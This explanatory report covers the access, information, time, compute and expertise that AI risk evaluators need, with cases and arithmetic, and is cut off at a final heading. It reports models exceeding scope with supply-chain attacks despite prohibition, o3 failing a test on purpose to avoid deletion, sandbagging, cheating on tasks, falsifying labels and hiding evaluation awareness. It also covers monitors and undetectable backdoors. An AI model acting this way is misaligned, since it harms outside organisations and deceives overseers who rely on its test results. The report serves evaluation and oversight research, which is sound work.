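# What AI Risk Evaluators Need: Access, Information, Time, Computing Power and Expertise

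## What evaluators are asked to find, and what limits the answer

An AI evaluation is a structured attempt to find out what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Risk evaluations test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's network, whether it deceives its users, and whether it could escape its developer's control. Most of the models are large language models, neural networks that a developer first trains on a vast amount of text and then trains further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. What the network learns is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers cannot yet identify all of a model's abilities by inspecting its weights, so they have to run the model, probe it and infer the rest.

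*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) found that developers' in-house teams carried out most evaluations of proprietary and unreleased models, and that developers chose which methods and results to disclose. Few outside organisations evaluate AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular as examples of specialised private evaluators. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Academic researchers also evaluate models, historically ones whose weights and data anyone can download, and OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's systems. Outside evaluators need the developer's consent for any access beyond the public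 product. As of December 2025, most had the same access as an ordinary customer, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

### Four claims that need different evidence

An evaluator may have to support a claim about what a model can do, what it tends to do, whether its safeguards hold, or whether the developer's argument for its safety is sound. Evidence that settles one of these claims can be nearly useless for another.

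The most familiar questions are about capability, such as whether a model can plan and carry out an attack on a computer network. The evaluator sets tasks of that kind and tries to get the best possible performance through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts and sometimes further training. Much of this work, called elicitation, goes into scaffolding, the software that lets a model run commands, keep notes and take many steps in a row. A success usually settles the question, unless it was a fluke or the answers had leaked. A failure is ambiguous, because the model may lack the capability or the evaluator may have failed to elicit it. The worst behaviour an evaluation finds is therefore only a lower bound on the worst the system could do, as Brundage and colleagues point out. A model may also be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, in which case its wrong answers look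 the same as those of an incapable model.

Propensity, what a model tends to do, calls for another kind of test. A model that can deceive a user may almost never do so, and pushing it hard towards deception reveals little about ordinary use. Evaluators need to measure how often the behaviour occurs under realistic conditions. Evaluation awareness makes this harder, because a model may be able to tell that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result. Apollo Research raised this concern about the low rates of deception it measured in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites that case in arguing that full internal transcripts could help evaluators tell whether a model is behaving well only because it is being tested.

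Safeguards are the measures that keep a capable model from causing harm, including refusal training, safety classifiers (separate filters that block harmful inputs or outputs) and monitoring of customer accounts. To measure capability, evaluators want the safeguards off, ideally with a helpful-only model (a version without refusal training), because otherwise a low score may only mean that the model refused. When they test the safeguards themselves, they want everything on, exactly as customers get it. Brundage and colleagues add that testers who attack a single system benefit from unlimited queries, but that special treatment would spoil a test of account monitoring. Such a test checks whether the company notices an abuser who splits a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces across several accounts.

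A developer may set out a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. An outside reviewer has to assess the reasoning as well as the measurements, asking whether the company ran its internal tests as described, whether the evidence is relevant to the conclusion, and what the argument leaves out. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about the company from a correct finding about one system. For example, the flagship product may be well controlled while an internal research model with broader permissions is not. They found few reviews of this kind. One early example is METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Most outside work still examined what models can do and, increasingly, what they tend to do.

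### What a clean result is worth

A false negative is an evaluation result that reports no danger where there is one. Weak elicitation, sandbagging, evaluation awareness or testing the wrong version of the model can cause it. A false positive overstates the danger. Charnock and colleagues argue that wider access reduces both errors, and that it reduces false positives because evaluators with more time and context can rerun a doubtful test.

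A hypothetical example shows how much the first error, missing a dangerous model, matters. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models are dangerous and that no test flags a harmless one. An evaluator with shallow access has a test that catches 40% of the dangerous models. It flags 40 and passes the other 60 along with the 900 harmless ones, so 60 of the 960 clean results are wrong, or 6.3%. An evaluator with deeper access has a test that catches 90%. It passes only 10 dangerous models, so 10 of the 910 clean results are wrong, or 1.1%.

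Both evaluators would report that they found no dangerous capability, but the first evaluator's result lowers the estimated chance of danger to just under two-thirds of what it was, while the second's lowers it to about a ninth.

With a prior chance *p* of danger and a test that catches a share *s* of dangerous models, the chance that remains after a clean result is

*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)].

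The assumption about false alarms matters little. If both tests wrongly flagged a tenth of the harmless models, the two figures would rise only to 6.9% and 1.2%. The prior matters a great deal. If a model is as likely to be dangerous as not before testing, the chance that it is dangerous after passing is 37.5% with the weak test and 9.1% with the strong one.

Repeating a test helps only if the second run can catch models the first one missed. Two independent runs of the 40% test would lower the remaining risk from 6.3% to 3.8%. But if the test missed the 60 models because their dangerous ability appears only after fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), a second run without fine-tuning would miss the same 60, and the risk would stay at 6.3%.

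In practice, evaluators do not know *s* for their own tests, and readers of their reports know even less about it. The best evidence is what the evaluators could do and what they tried. This is why Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had and what methods they used.

### Five inputs

Five things affect that catch rate. Model access is what an evaluator can do to the model. Information covers non-public documents, data, internal results and staff testimony about how the developer built, tested and used the model. Time limits how many ideas evaluators can try and how many broken tests they can fix. Computing power lets them repeat attempts and do any further training. Expertise is the skill to choose the right attempt.

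Researchers divide these needs differently. Charnock and colleagues separate model access, information and time, and hold staffing constant, so that a longer evaluation means more expert hours. Casper and colleagues count computing resources and engineering help from the developer as a form of information access, but also warn that poor funding, which affects computing and skills, can ruin an audit whatever access the auditors have. That warning seems right, because Brundage and colleagues report that outside assessors generally work with a fraction of a developer's computing budget, personnel and specialised tools, and more generous permissions alone would not change that.

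The inputs also interact. Evaluators with only a few days will not get through many internal documents, so a short deadline makes disclosure less useful. Deeper model access can partly make up for a short deadline. For example, evaluators need fewer samples to reach a precise estimate if they can see log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to each possible next word or piece of a word. Charnock and colleagues give both examples but doubt that one kind of access can replace another. Their main case is the backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. Evaluators whose only access to the model is through queries would find a backdoor very hard to detect, even if they had the full training data and the developer's specification.

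### Levels of model access

Model access has a more developed vocabulary than the other four needs, and most of it comes from software testing. With black-box access, an evaluator can send inputs to a model and read its outputs but cannot see or change its internals. With grey-box access, the evaluator also gets some further access, such as token probabilities, some internal states, or fine-tuning through an interface. White-box access is full use of the model's weights, activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing an input) and gradients (which indicate how a small change to an input or weight would alter a result).

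Casper and colleagues added two terms. "Outside-the-box" access means access to non-public information about development and deployment. "De facto white-box" access lets an evaluator run any procedure on the model through an interface, but not copy the weights. The second term is useful because it distinguishes being able to study a model's internals from having the weights, which can stay on the developer's servers.

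Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three access levels. AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information, AL2 grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 white-box access with comprehensive information. They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for step changes or when the release decision depends on the result. They match these levels to three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Every level assumes at least 20 business days of testing.

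| What the evaluator gets | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Access level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Black-box | Black-box | AL1 |
| Helpful-only version; earlier training checkpoints | Not listed | Black-box | AL1 |
| The model's written reasoning | Not listed | Black-box | AL1 |
| Safety classifiers switched on or off | Not listed | Black-box | AL1 |
| Token probabilities | Grey-box | Grey-box | AL2 |
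| Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | De facto white-box or white-box | Grey-box | AL2 |
| Some internal activations | Grey-box | Grey-box | None named |
| Fine-tuning with the evaluator's own loss function | Not listed separately | White-box | AL3 |
| All activations and gradients | De facto white-box or white-box | White-box | AL3 |
| A copy of the weights | White-box only | Not listed | None named |
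| Documents, data and internal results | Outside-the-box | A separate scale: minimal, substantial, comprehensive | AL1 to AL3, rising |

The definitions of access levels differ most plainly on fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues rule it out at the grey-box level and give OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 as an example of an interface that runs a procedure on a model's weights. Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning by how much the evaluator controls. Supplying custom training data is grey-box, while choosing the loss function (the formula that scores the model's errors during training) is white-box. Brundage and colleagues put custom fine-tuning and helpful-only models under outside-the-box access, and the model's written reasoning under grey-box. Stephen Casper is an author of all three papers, so the differences reflect unsettled conventions rather than rival schools.

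It is also unclear which level of access includes activations. Casper and colleagues mention some activations as grey-box information, but in their chart of techniques, studying a model's internal mechanisms requires at least de facto white-box access. Charnock and colleagues also class partial activations as grey-box but omit them from the list for AL2.

An evaluator who reports "grey-box access" may or may not have been able to fine-tune the model, and that difference could move a test result much of the way between 40% and 90%. A list of the techniques used is more informative than the label. AL1 is also more than the bare minimum its name suggests. It includes helpful-only versions, checkpoints, written reasoning and a fair amount of detail about safety filters. Ordinary customer access, the usual arrangement at the end of 2025, falls short of AL1.

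AL numbers are also easy to confuse with the AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, that Brundage and colleagues proposed in the same month. An AL describes what the evaluator receives, while an AAL describes how much confidence the finished audit deserves, given its access, methods and duration. AAL-1 is an audit of one system, typically over a few weeks, with black-box access and limited internal information. AAL-2 takes months and adds grey-box access and interviews with staff from several departments. Audits at these two levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception by the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant to catch such deception, but Brundage and colleagues judged them not yet feasible.

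### The tests of 2023

Much of this debate goes back to tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude by ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center that later became METR. METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (17 March 2023) described the tests. The team was looking for what *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) calls autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability of a model-driven agent to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles.

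ARC Evals thought it highly unlikely that casual users of these versions could come close to the threshold without access to fine-tuning. But it also noted that the quality of scaffolding and prompting seemed to make a significant difference, and that a developer's fine-tuning for unrelated purposes could raise the relevant abilities.

Each of those conditions was a gap in the test. OpenAI had given the team several early versions of GPT-4, but not the released version, which could handle longer texts and solved problems better, both of which were relevant to the earlier versions' weaknesses. The team also could not fine-tune the model, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* did not cover custom fine-tuning. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require tests on the final model, with the testers doing their own fine-tuning. After reading the final report, Anthropic said it could have helped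 the testers find more concerning behaviour if it had known the details of their approach, because most of the skill in getting models to perform near their limits was inside AI companies. Casper and colleagues cite this statement as evidence that technical help is valuable.

In a later statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR asked people not to regard it as having audited either model. It described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations. A non-disclosure agreement covered all of the work, the team had no right to share its findings with outsiders, and nobody had formally committed to letting the findings affect a release. The statement also conceded that the team had lacked the access for a proper evaluation. According to Casper and colleagues, the team had black-box access, meaning it could prompt the models and read their outputs.

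## What inputs and outputs alone can show

In a black-box evaluation, the evaluator chooses a threat, writes tasks that represent it, runs the model on them, scores the results and draws a conclusion.

Zero Energy, the hardest hacking test AISI had built by the end of 2026, shows what evaluators can learn from inputs and outputs alone. It tests whether a model can break into a well-defended company network on its own. AISI spent five months building a simulated network with help from the security company SpecterOps, and did not plant any weaknesses in it. Each model's only objective was to gain administrative control of the company's research systems, and AISI gave it no advice on how to do so. Scoring was easy because a model succeeded only if it obtained proof of control. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra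 succeeded in all 12 attempts, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats. Nobody was defending the network, which was small and had no real users, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But AISI also noted that better scaffolding or a human steering the model could have improved the results, which it described as a minimum. The test therefore shows that two models could take over this network under these conditions, but it shows much less about any particular company's network.

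Black-box testing can evaluate the whole system, with its filters and tools, as customers will use it. It also requires little trust in the developer, because a model that completes a dangerous task is capable of it, whatever the developer says about its training. The evaluator does have to trust that the model behind the interface is the one the developer named. Other teams can repeat the test if they still have access to the same model. Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators to keep stable access to a version even after a newer one replaces it.

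### What a thousand clean samples prove

Suppose a model produces a harmful output with probability *q* each time someone uses it. The chance that *n* independent samples are all clean is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which this chance falls to 5%, since any higher rate would have produced at least one bad output more than 95% of the time. Solving for *q* gives

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

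because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

A thousand clean samples are compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, which would produce up to 30,000 harmful outputs if people used the model 10 million times. Ten thousand clean samples would lower that maximum to 3,000. Evaluators would need 10 million clean samples to lower it to three, which is as many samples as the uses they are trying to predict. The true number could be zero in every case, but the test cannot establish that.

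The same arithmetic applies to successes. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%.

The formula assumes that the samples are independent, but they often are not. An evaluator who writes 100 scenarios and runs each five times has 500 samples. But if the model always does the same thing within a scenario, the evaluator has observed only 100 cases, and the upper bound after a clean result is 3%, not 0.6%.

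A bigger problem is that the bound covers only inputs like the ones tested. Suppose 1% of real use is of a kind the evaluators never thought of, and the model fails in half of those cases. The overall failure rate is then 0.5%, or 50,000 failures in 10 million uses, yet the test would show no failures however many samples the evaluators took. Attackers make this worse because they look for inputs that make the model fail. If one phrase reliably defeats the safeguards, the failure rate for anyone who knows it is close to 100%, even if the average over ordinary requests is tiny.

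No number of extra samples from the same set of tasks fixes this. More generally, Casper and colleagues state that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. OpenAI gave a similar warning about its own tests when it revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

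### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues list five limitations of black-box access. Cathy O'Neil, who runs an algorithmic auditing company, rejected all five as objections to auditing in *Black box auditing is fine*, a 2024 post on her blog mathbabe.

| Limitation, according to Casper and colleagues | Reply by O'Neil |
|---|---|
| There are too many possible inputs, so evaluators have to guess which ones matter | Auditors can use the historical record of how a system treated real people |
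| Evaluators cannot study filters and other components separately | An audit should establish whether something is going wrong; finding out where is someone else's job |
| Results depend on the chosen inputs, and a system can pass a discrimination test while its reasoning remains biased | The reasoning does not matter if the system consistently passes a good set of tests |
| Explanations based on inputs and outputs often get the causes wrong | Explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense, so auditors should test for harm |
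| Evaluators learn little about how to fix a failure | Engineers fix failures, and an auditor who also did so would have a conflict of interest |

O'Neil is right about claims that concern how a system treats a known population. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a hospital's software gives Black patients less care than white patients with the same needs. If the hospital has recorded every decision, the auditor can compare the outcomes directly. The inputs are the real cases, so nobody has to guess which ones matter, and looking inside the software would add little to the verdict. O'Neil also seems right that an auditor can report a harm without knowing how to remove it.

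But her method needs data that most evaluators of language models do not have. Companies supply the records for her work, sometimes because a regulator insists. Casper and colleagues would count such deployment data as outside-the-box access, so her audits are not purely black-box by their definition. An unreleased model has no record of public use, and even a long record of ordinary use may contain few attempts by a skilled attacker.

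O'Neil accepts a system that "consistently" passes its tests, but consistency on a finite set of tests is weak evidence that a rare or deliberately triggered failure will not happen. Casper and colleagues are right on this point, and they add that a developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

Components also matter for dangerous capabilities. Suppose a product gives a harmful answer to 1% of harmful requests. The model may refuse the other 99% itself, or it may comply every time while a separate filter catches 99% of the answers. Customers would see the same rate either way. But if someone gets around the filter or steals the weights, the first model still refuses most harmful requests, while the second refuses none. An evaluator judging how dangerous the model is therefore needs to know which case applies, though an auditor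 checking only whether the product is causing harm today does not.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

There is also a mathematical limit on what queries can reveal. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied a malicious trainer who plants a backdoor in a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. For example, a firm hired by a bank to train a model that approves or rejects loans could build in a secret way to alter any application slightly so that the model approves it.

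The first result concerns testers who can only query the model. The trainer can add a backdoor to any such model with a digital signature scheme, which lets the holder of a secret key produce codes that others can check but cannot forge. The altered model checks whether some details of the input form a valid signature. If they do, it gives the answer the trainer wants, and otherwise it behaves like the original. The trainer has the key and can trigger the backdoor every time, but a tester would have to forge a signature to find an input that sets it off. The result assumes that no efficient algorithm can forge one, and the security of ordinary digital signatures depends on the same assumption. If it holds, no practical amount of querying will expose the backdoor.

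White-box access reveals this particular construction, because an engineer who looks closely at the model's architecture can see that someone has added a signature mechanism (TechTalks, *Machine learning has a backdoor problem*, 2022).

The second result applies to evaluators who can inspect everything in the finished model. It covers a narrower family of methods, called learning over random features, which start from randomly generated transformations of the input. The malicious trainer uses the prescribed algorithm and the prescribed data but tampers with the random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can then tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even if the evaluator has the architecture, the weights and the training data.

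Goldwasser and colleagues call their findings decisive negative results for current forms of accountability when one party trains a model for another. The findings rule out a general method that inspects any finished classifier and certifies that it has no backdoor, but they do not show that every backdoor is undetectable. A trainer must deliberately build in the cryptographic protection, and the second proof does not cover large language models. White-box inspection can still find many faults, including the signature mechanism in the first construction.

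In the second proof, the trainer can choose only the random numbers, so an evaluator could block this method by supplying those numbers and checking that the trainer used them. Evaluators would need to ask to oversee the training itself, because no amount of access to the finished model can replace that oversight.

### Which version of the model?

Two evaluators can both have black-box access and still test very different things, because developers can supply different versions of a model.

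The public product is the right version for testing safeguards, but its refusals and filters make it a poor one for measuring capability. Charnock and colleagues add that limits on the number of requests may leave evaluators with too few runs for a reliable estimate. The model is also already in use, so the results come too late to affect the release.

A pre-release checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, lets evaluators start earlier. Comparing several checkpoints can show when an ability or an unwanted behavior appeared. The released model may differ from the one the evaluators tested, as it did with GPT-4 in 2023, so someone has to repeat the main tests on the final version.

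A helpful-only model is a better guide to what someone could do with the product after getting around its refusal training. But its weights differ from the product's, so evaluators can't take its rate of harmful answers as the product's.

Switching off the safety classifiers doesn't change the model, so evaluators who can run the same tasks with the classifiers on and off can estimate how much protection the classifiers provide. With the classifiers off, a refusal must come from the model or its instructions. A helpful-only model may still look safe if active classifiers block its answers, so evaluators who want to measure capability often need both a helpful-only model and the classifiers switched off.

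Each version supports a different claim, so developers and evaluators can appear to disagree when they do not. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reported in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* that OpenAI responded to the Zero Energy result by saying that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests. That difference is relevant to what a customer could do with the product, but it does not weaken AISI's finding about what the underlying model could do.

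### GPT-6 Astra with its classifiers off

AISI had used the same kind of access to study propensity. On 28 September 2026 it published tests of whether GPT-6 Astra would attack outsiders without permission while working on a hacking exercise. AISI tested this because, in several incidents that year, models had gone beyond their assigned targets during evaluations and acted against real organisations.

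*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test using 100 scenarios written by a language model. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software that the target depends on. In each scenario, the tested model had a difficult exercise with a defined set of permitted targets, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other language models simulated every response from the outside world, so the tested model could not reach any real system. The evaluators ran each scenario five times, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off and with access to the model's full chain of thought. Language models graded the runs, and researchers checked the grading.

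GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside software project in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5, which the evaluators tested on fewer scenarios, never did. The percentages come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

The classifiers are meant to block this kind of activity before it starts, and Souly and colleagues think they would probably have stopped much of it. Evaluators testing only the protected product might have seen low rates for all three models and missed the difference between them. Testing with the classifiers off showed that the newer model was much more likely to go beyond its instructions, which matters to anyone who relies on the model's own behaviour as a second safeguard. The test cannot give the rate for the public product, because the evaluators did not run the same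 scenarios with the classifiers on.

The gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the five runs of each scenario counted as one observation, the gap would be more than four times its standard error, the usual measure of chance variation. The zero for GPT-5.5 is less informative. A result of zero in fifty runs, for example, would still be consistent with a true rate of up to 5.8%, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's.

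Ten of the 100 scenarios were ones that had most often led GPT-6 Astra out of scope in early testing. GPT-6 Astra attempted the full attack in 26 of 50 runs on those ten and in about 27% of runs on the other 90, so the ten alone do not account for the result. Because the evaluators had asked for scenarios likely to bring out the behaviour, even the 27% rate does not estimate how often it would occur in ordinary work.

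The measured rate also depended heavily on the wording of the input. When the evaluators added a sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, the number of runs showing the behaviour on the ten scenarios fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. A developer could read this as evidence that clear instructions solve most of the problem, though the behaviour still occurred in about one run in twelve despite an explicit prohibition.

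Souly and colleagues give reasons why the true rates could be higher or lower. Some runs ended before the model finished an attack it had begun, so longer runs might have shown higher rates. On the other hand, GPT-6 Astra often questioned whether its surroundings were real, and sometimes gave this as a reason to proceed. It did so more often than the earlier models, which may explain part of the increase, but the evaluators could not tell how much. They also point out that the model sometimes attacked targets it had described as probably real, and that breaking the rules of the exercise was a failure to follow instructions whether or not the targets were real.

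The test also covered only one type of misconduct, which evaluators knew to look for because it had already happened. Souly and colleagues thought it very unlikely that they had found every relevant kind of bad behaviour. AISI's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), examined an Anthropic model involved in one of the incidents. It again used 100 simulated scenarios with the cyber classifiers disabled on every model.

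### What developers have shared

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, collected information on evaluator access for the late-2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. Much of it comes from the companies' answers to a survey. The table lists the model versions that each company reported sharing or that its published documents mention. A base model is one that has not yet been trained to follow instructions and refuse requests.

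| Developer | Model in the index | Versions shared with outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | Normal filters on; filters off; helpful-only or base model; early checkpoints and final release candidates |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Preview version with filters off |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Pre-release snapshots |
| xAI | Grok-4 | Helpful-only or base model |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6 | Helpful-only or base model |
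| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | Llama 4, R1, Qwen3-Max | None mentioned |

For OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai, the filter and helpful-only entries show the most access any outside evaluator received, so some evaluators may have had less. OpenAI listed nine outside organisations that had tested GPT-5, but the index does not show which of them had the helpful-only version for which tests. xAI did not name its evaluators.

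## What access to a model's written reasoning adds

When AISI tested GPT-6 Astra for supply-chain attacks, it could read the model's raw chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working on a problem, before it answers. Developers train reasoning models to use this text much as a person uses rough paper. It can contain plans, calculations, abandoned attempts, comments on the instructions and guesses about who set the task.

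GPT-6 Astra's commands showed that it attacked outside targets, and its reasoning made it much less likely that it had simply misunderstood the limits of the exercise. According to OpenAI, AISI looked at a subset of runs chosen as likely to lead the model astray and found that it considered which targets were in scope in every run, and often attacked anyway. In some runs it asked the user for permission, received only automated messages, noted this in its reasoning, and went ahead.

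Users of commercial products often see only a summary of the reasoning, which can easily omit a model's passing remark that the task looks like a test. The final answer is an even worse substitute for the full reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave misleading hints to models with publicly downloadable weights. In 55.4% of the cases where a model acknowledged the hint's influence in its reasoning, someone reading only the answer would have missed that influence. The benefit of seeing the reasoning also depends on who is reading it and what else they can see. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a test in which the extra value of summaries and full reasoning for predicting whether an answer was correct varied substantially with the reader's ability and how much of the prompt the reader could see.

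### Telling inability from a hidden refusal

A model can refuse a task while appearing to try, which is harder to recognise than an open refusal. To study this, METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform without getting caught. METR chose that model partly because Anthropic's interface exposed the raw reasoning. In one run, the model's reasoning contained a plan to pose as a weaker model by acting confused, making a few errors and settling on a wrong formula. The output alone would have looked like an honest failure.

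These runs are part of METR's *MALT* (2025), a collection of 10,919 transcripts of models working on software and research tasks. METR used it to test how well other language models could monitor these transcripts for bad behaviour. The best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs while wrongly flagging 5% of the harmless ones. Access to the reasoning greatly helped monitors detect sandbagging but made little difference for cheating, probably because cheating leaves traces in the code a model writes.

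A false-alarm rate of 5% creates a lot of review work if sandbagging is rare. If a model sandbagged in 10 of 10,000 runs, the monitor would catch eight or nine of them but also flag about 500 harmless runs. People would have to read the flagged transcripts to find the real cases.

The catch rate may also be too high. METR had to tell the model to sandbag and then had another model delete references to those instructions from the reasoning. It found no severe sandbagging in ordinary runs. It also warns that models may be capable of subtler strategies than those in its examples.

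O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that underperformed without being told to. In a chemistry test, OpenAI's o3 found a hidden note warning that a high score would lead to a model's deletion. It worked out the correct answers and then failed the test on purpose. METR looked for similar evidence of deliberate underperformance when it evaluated GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an automated review of the model's reasoning helped it decide that such underperformance was unlikely.

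### Cheating, and three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, and the result depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating. Through an interface, METR had access to the final model, a "railfree" version without safeguards, and the raw chain of thought (METR, 2026). OpenAI also supplied a setup guide for its Codex coding software, answers to a risk questionnaire, and information about incidents inside the company. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI had to approve its report, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

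METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a secret set of tests. In another, it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same scaffolding.

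METR did not report how many attempts it found through the reasoning and how many through the model's actions. Both of its examples would be visible in the actions, which fits the result from MALT. The reasoning can still help establish whether a model knew it was breaking the rules. In 2025 METR used simple monitoring of the reasoning to catalogue cheating by earlier models, and concluded that the models knew users did not want this behaviour and did it anyway.

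| How METR counted cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to complete it without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

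Finding the cheating therefore kept METR from publishing a misleading number, but did not let it work out the correct one. METR still judged that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of rival models, based on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend.

### Stated suspicion of being tested

Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra for three days before release and could see its reasoning for two of them. In one simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the reasoning, this would look like a large improvement in honesty, but across Apollo's tests GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation in 41.1% of samples, and in 50.6% when allowed to reason for longest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial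 evidence for or against the model's alignment.

Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it could not make the most helpful comparison. It used GPT-5.5 instead, which voiced such suspicions in 27.7% of samples at the lower of the two reasoning settings. Readers of Apollo's results therefore can't tell whether the drop in falsified labels came with a rise in suspicion.

AISI had a similar gap when it studied whether models would sabotage AI safety research. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), it had the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not of GPT-5. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. With reasoning switched off, they still mentioned it in their ordinary output, in 26.5% and 12.7% of cases.

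A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so a lower rate of stated awareness does not necessarily mean that the model recognises fewer tests. O'Brien reports that in AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. To detect unstated awareness, evaluators need access to the model's internal activity.

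### Changing what the model has written

A model's statement that it may be in a test might not affect what it does next. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI investigated this with o3 by editing its reasoning and measuring the rate of covert actions, in which the model misbehaves and hides it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that removing reasoning about being tested raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such reasoning lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

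The starting rates differ, presumably because researchers can remove this reasoning only from runs that contain it. In both cases, o3 behaved better when its reasoning included the idea that someone was testing it. The experiment is better evidence of cause than a comparison of runs where o3 suspected a test with runs where it didn't, since those might also differ in how artificial the scenario was. One weakness is that the edited text is not quite what the model would have written. The model may also still recognise a test after a sentence about it is deleted, so even 24.2% may be lower than the rate in real use.

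Ordinary query access does not allow this experiment. A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it. To edit the reasoning, an evaluator has to stop the model partway, change what it has written, and have it continue as if the changed text were its own. An ordinary interface only lets users send messages, so if a user pastes in altered reasoning, the model receives it as something the user wrote. Evaluators need an interface that lets them write in the part of the text reserved for the model's reasoning, but they don't need the weights. An access agreement that promises "chain-of-thought access" may let evaluators read the reasoning but not edit it.

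### When the reasoning leaves out the cause

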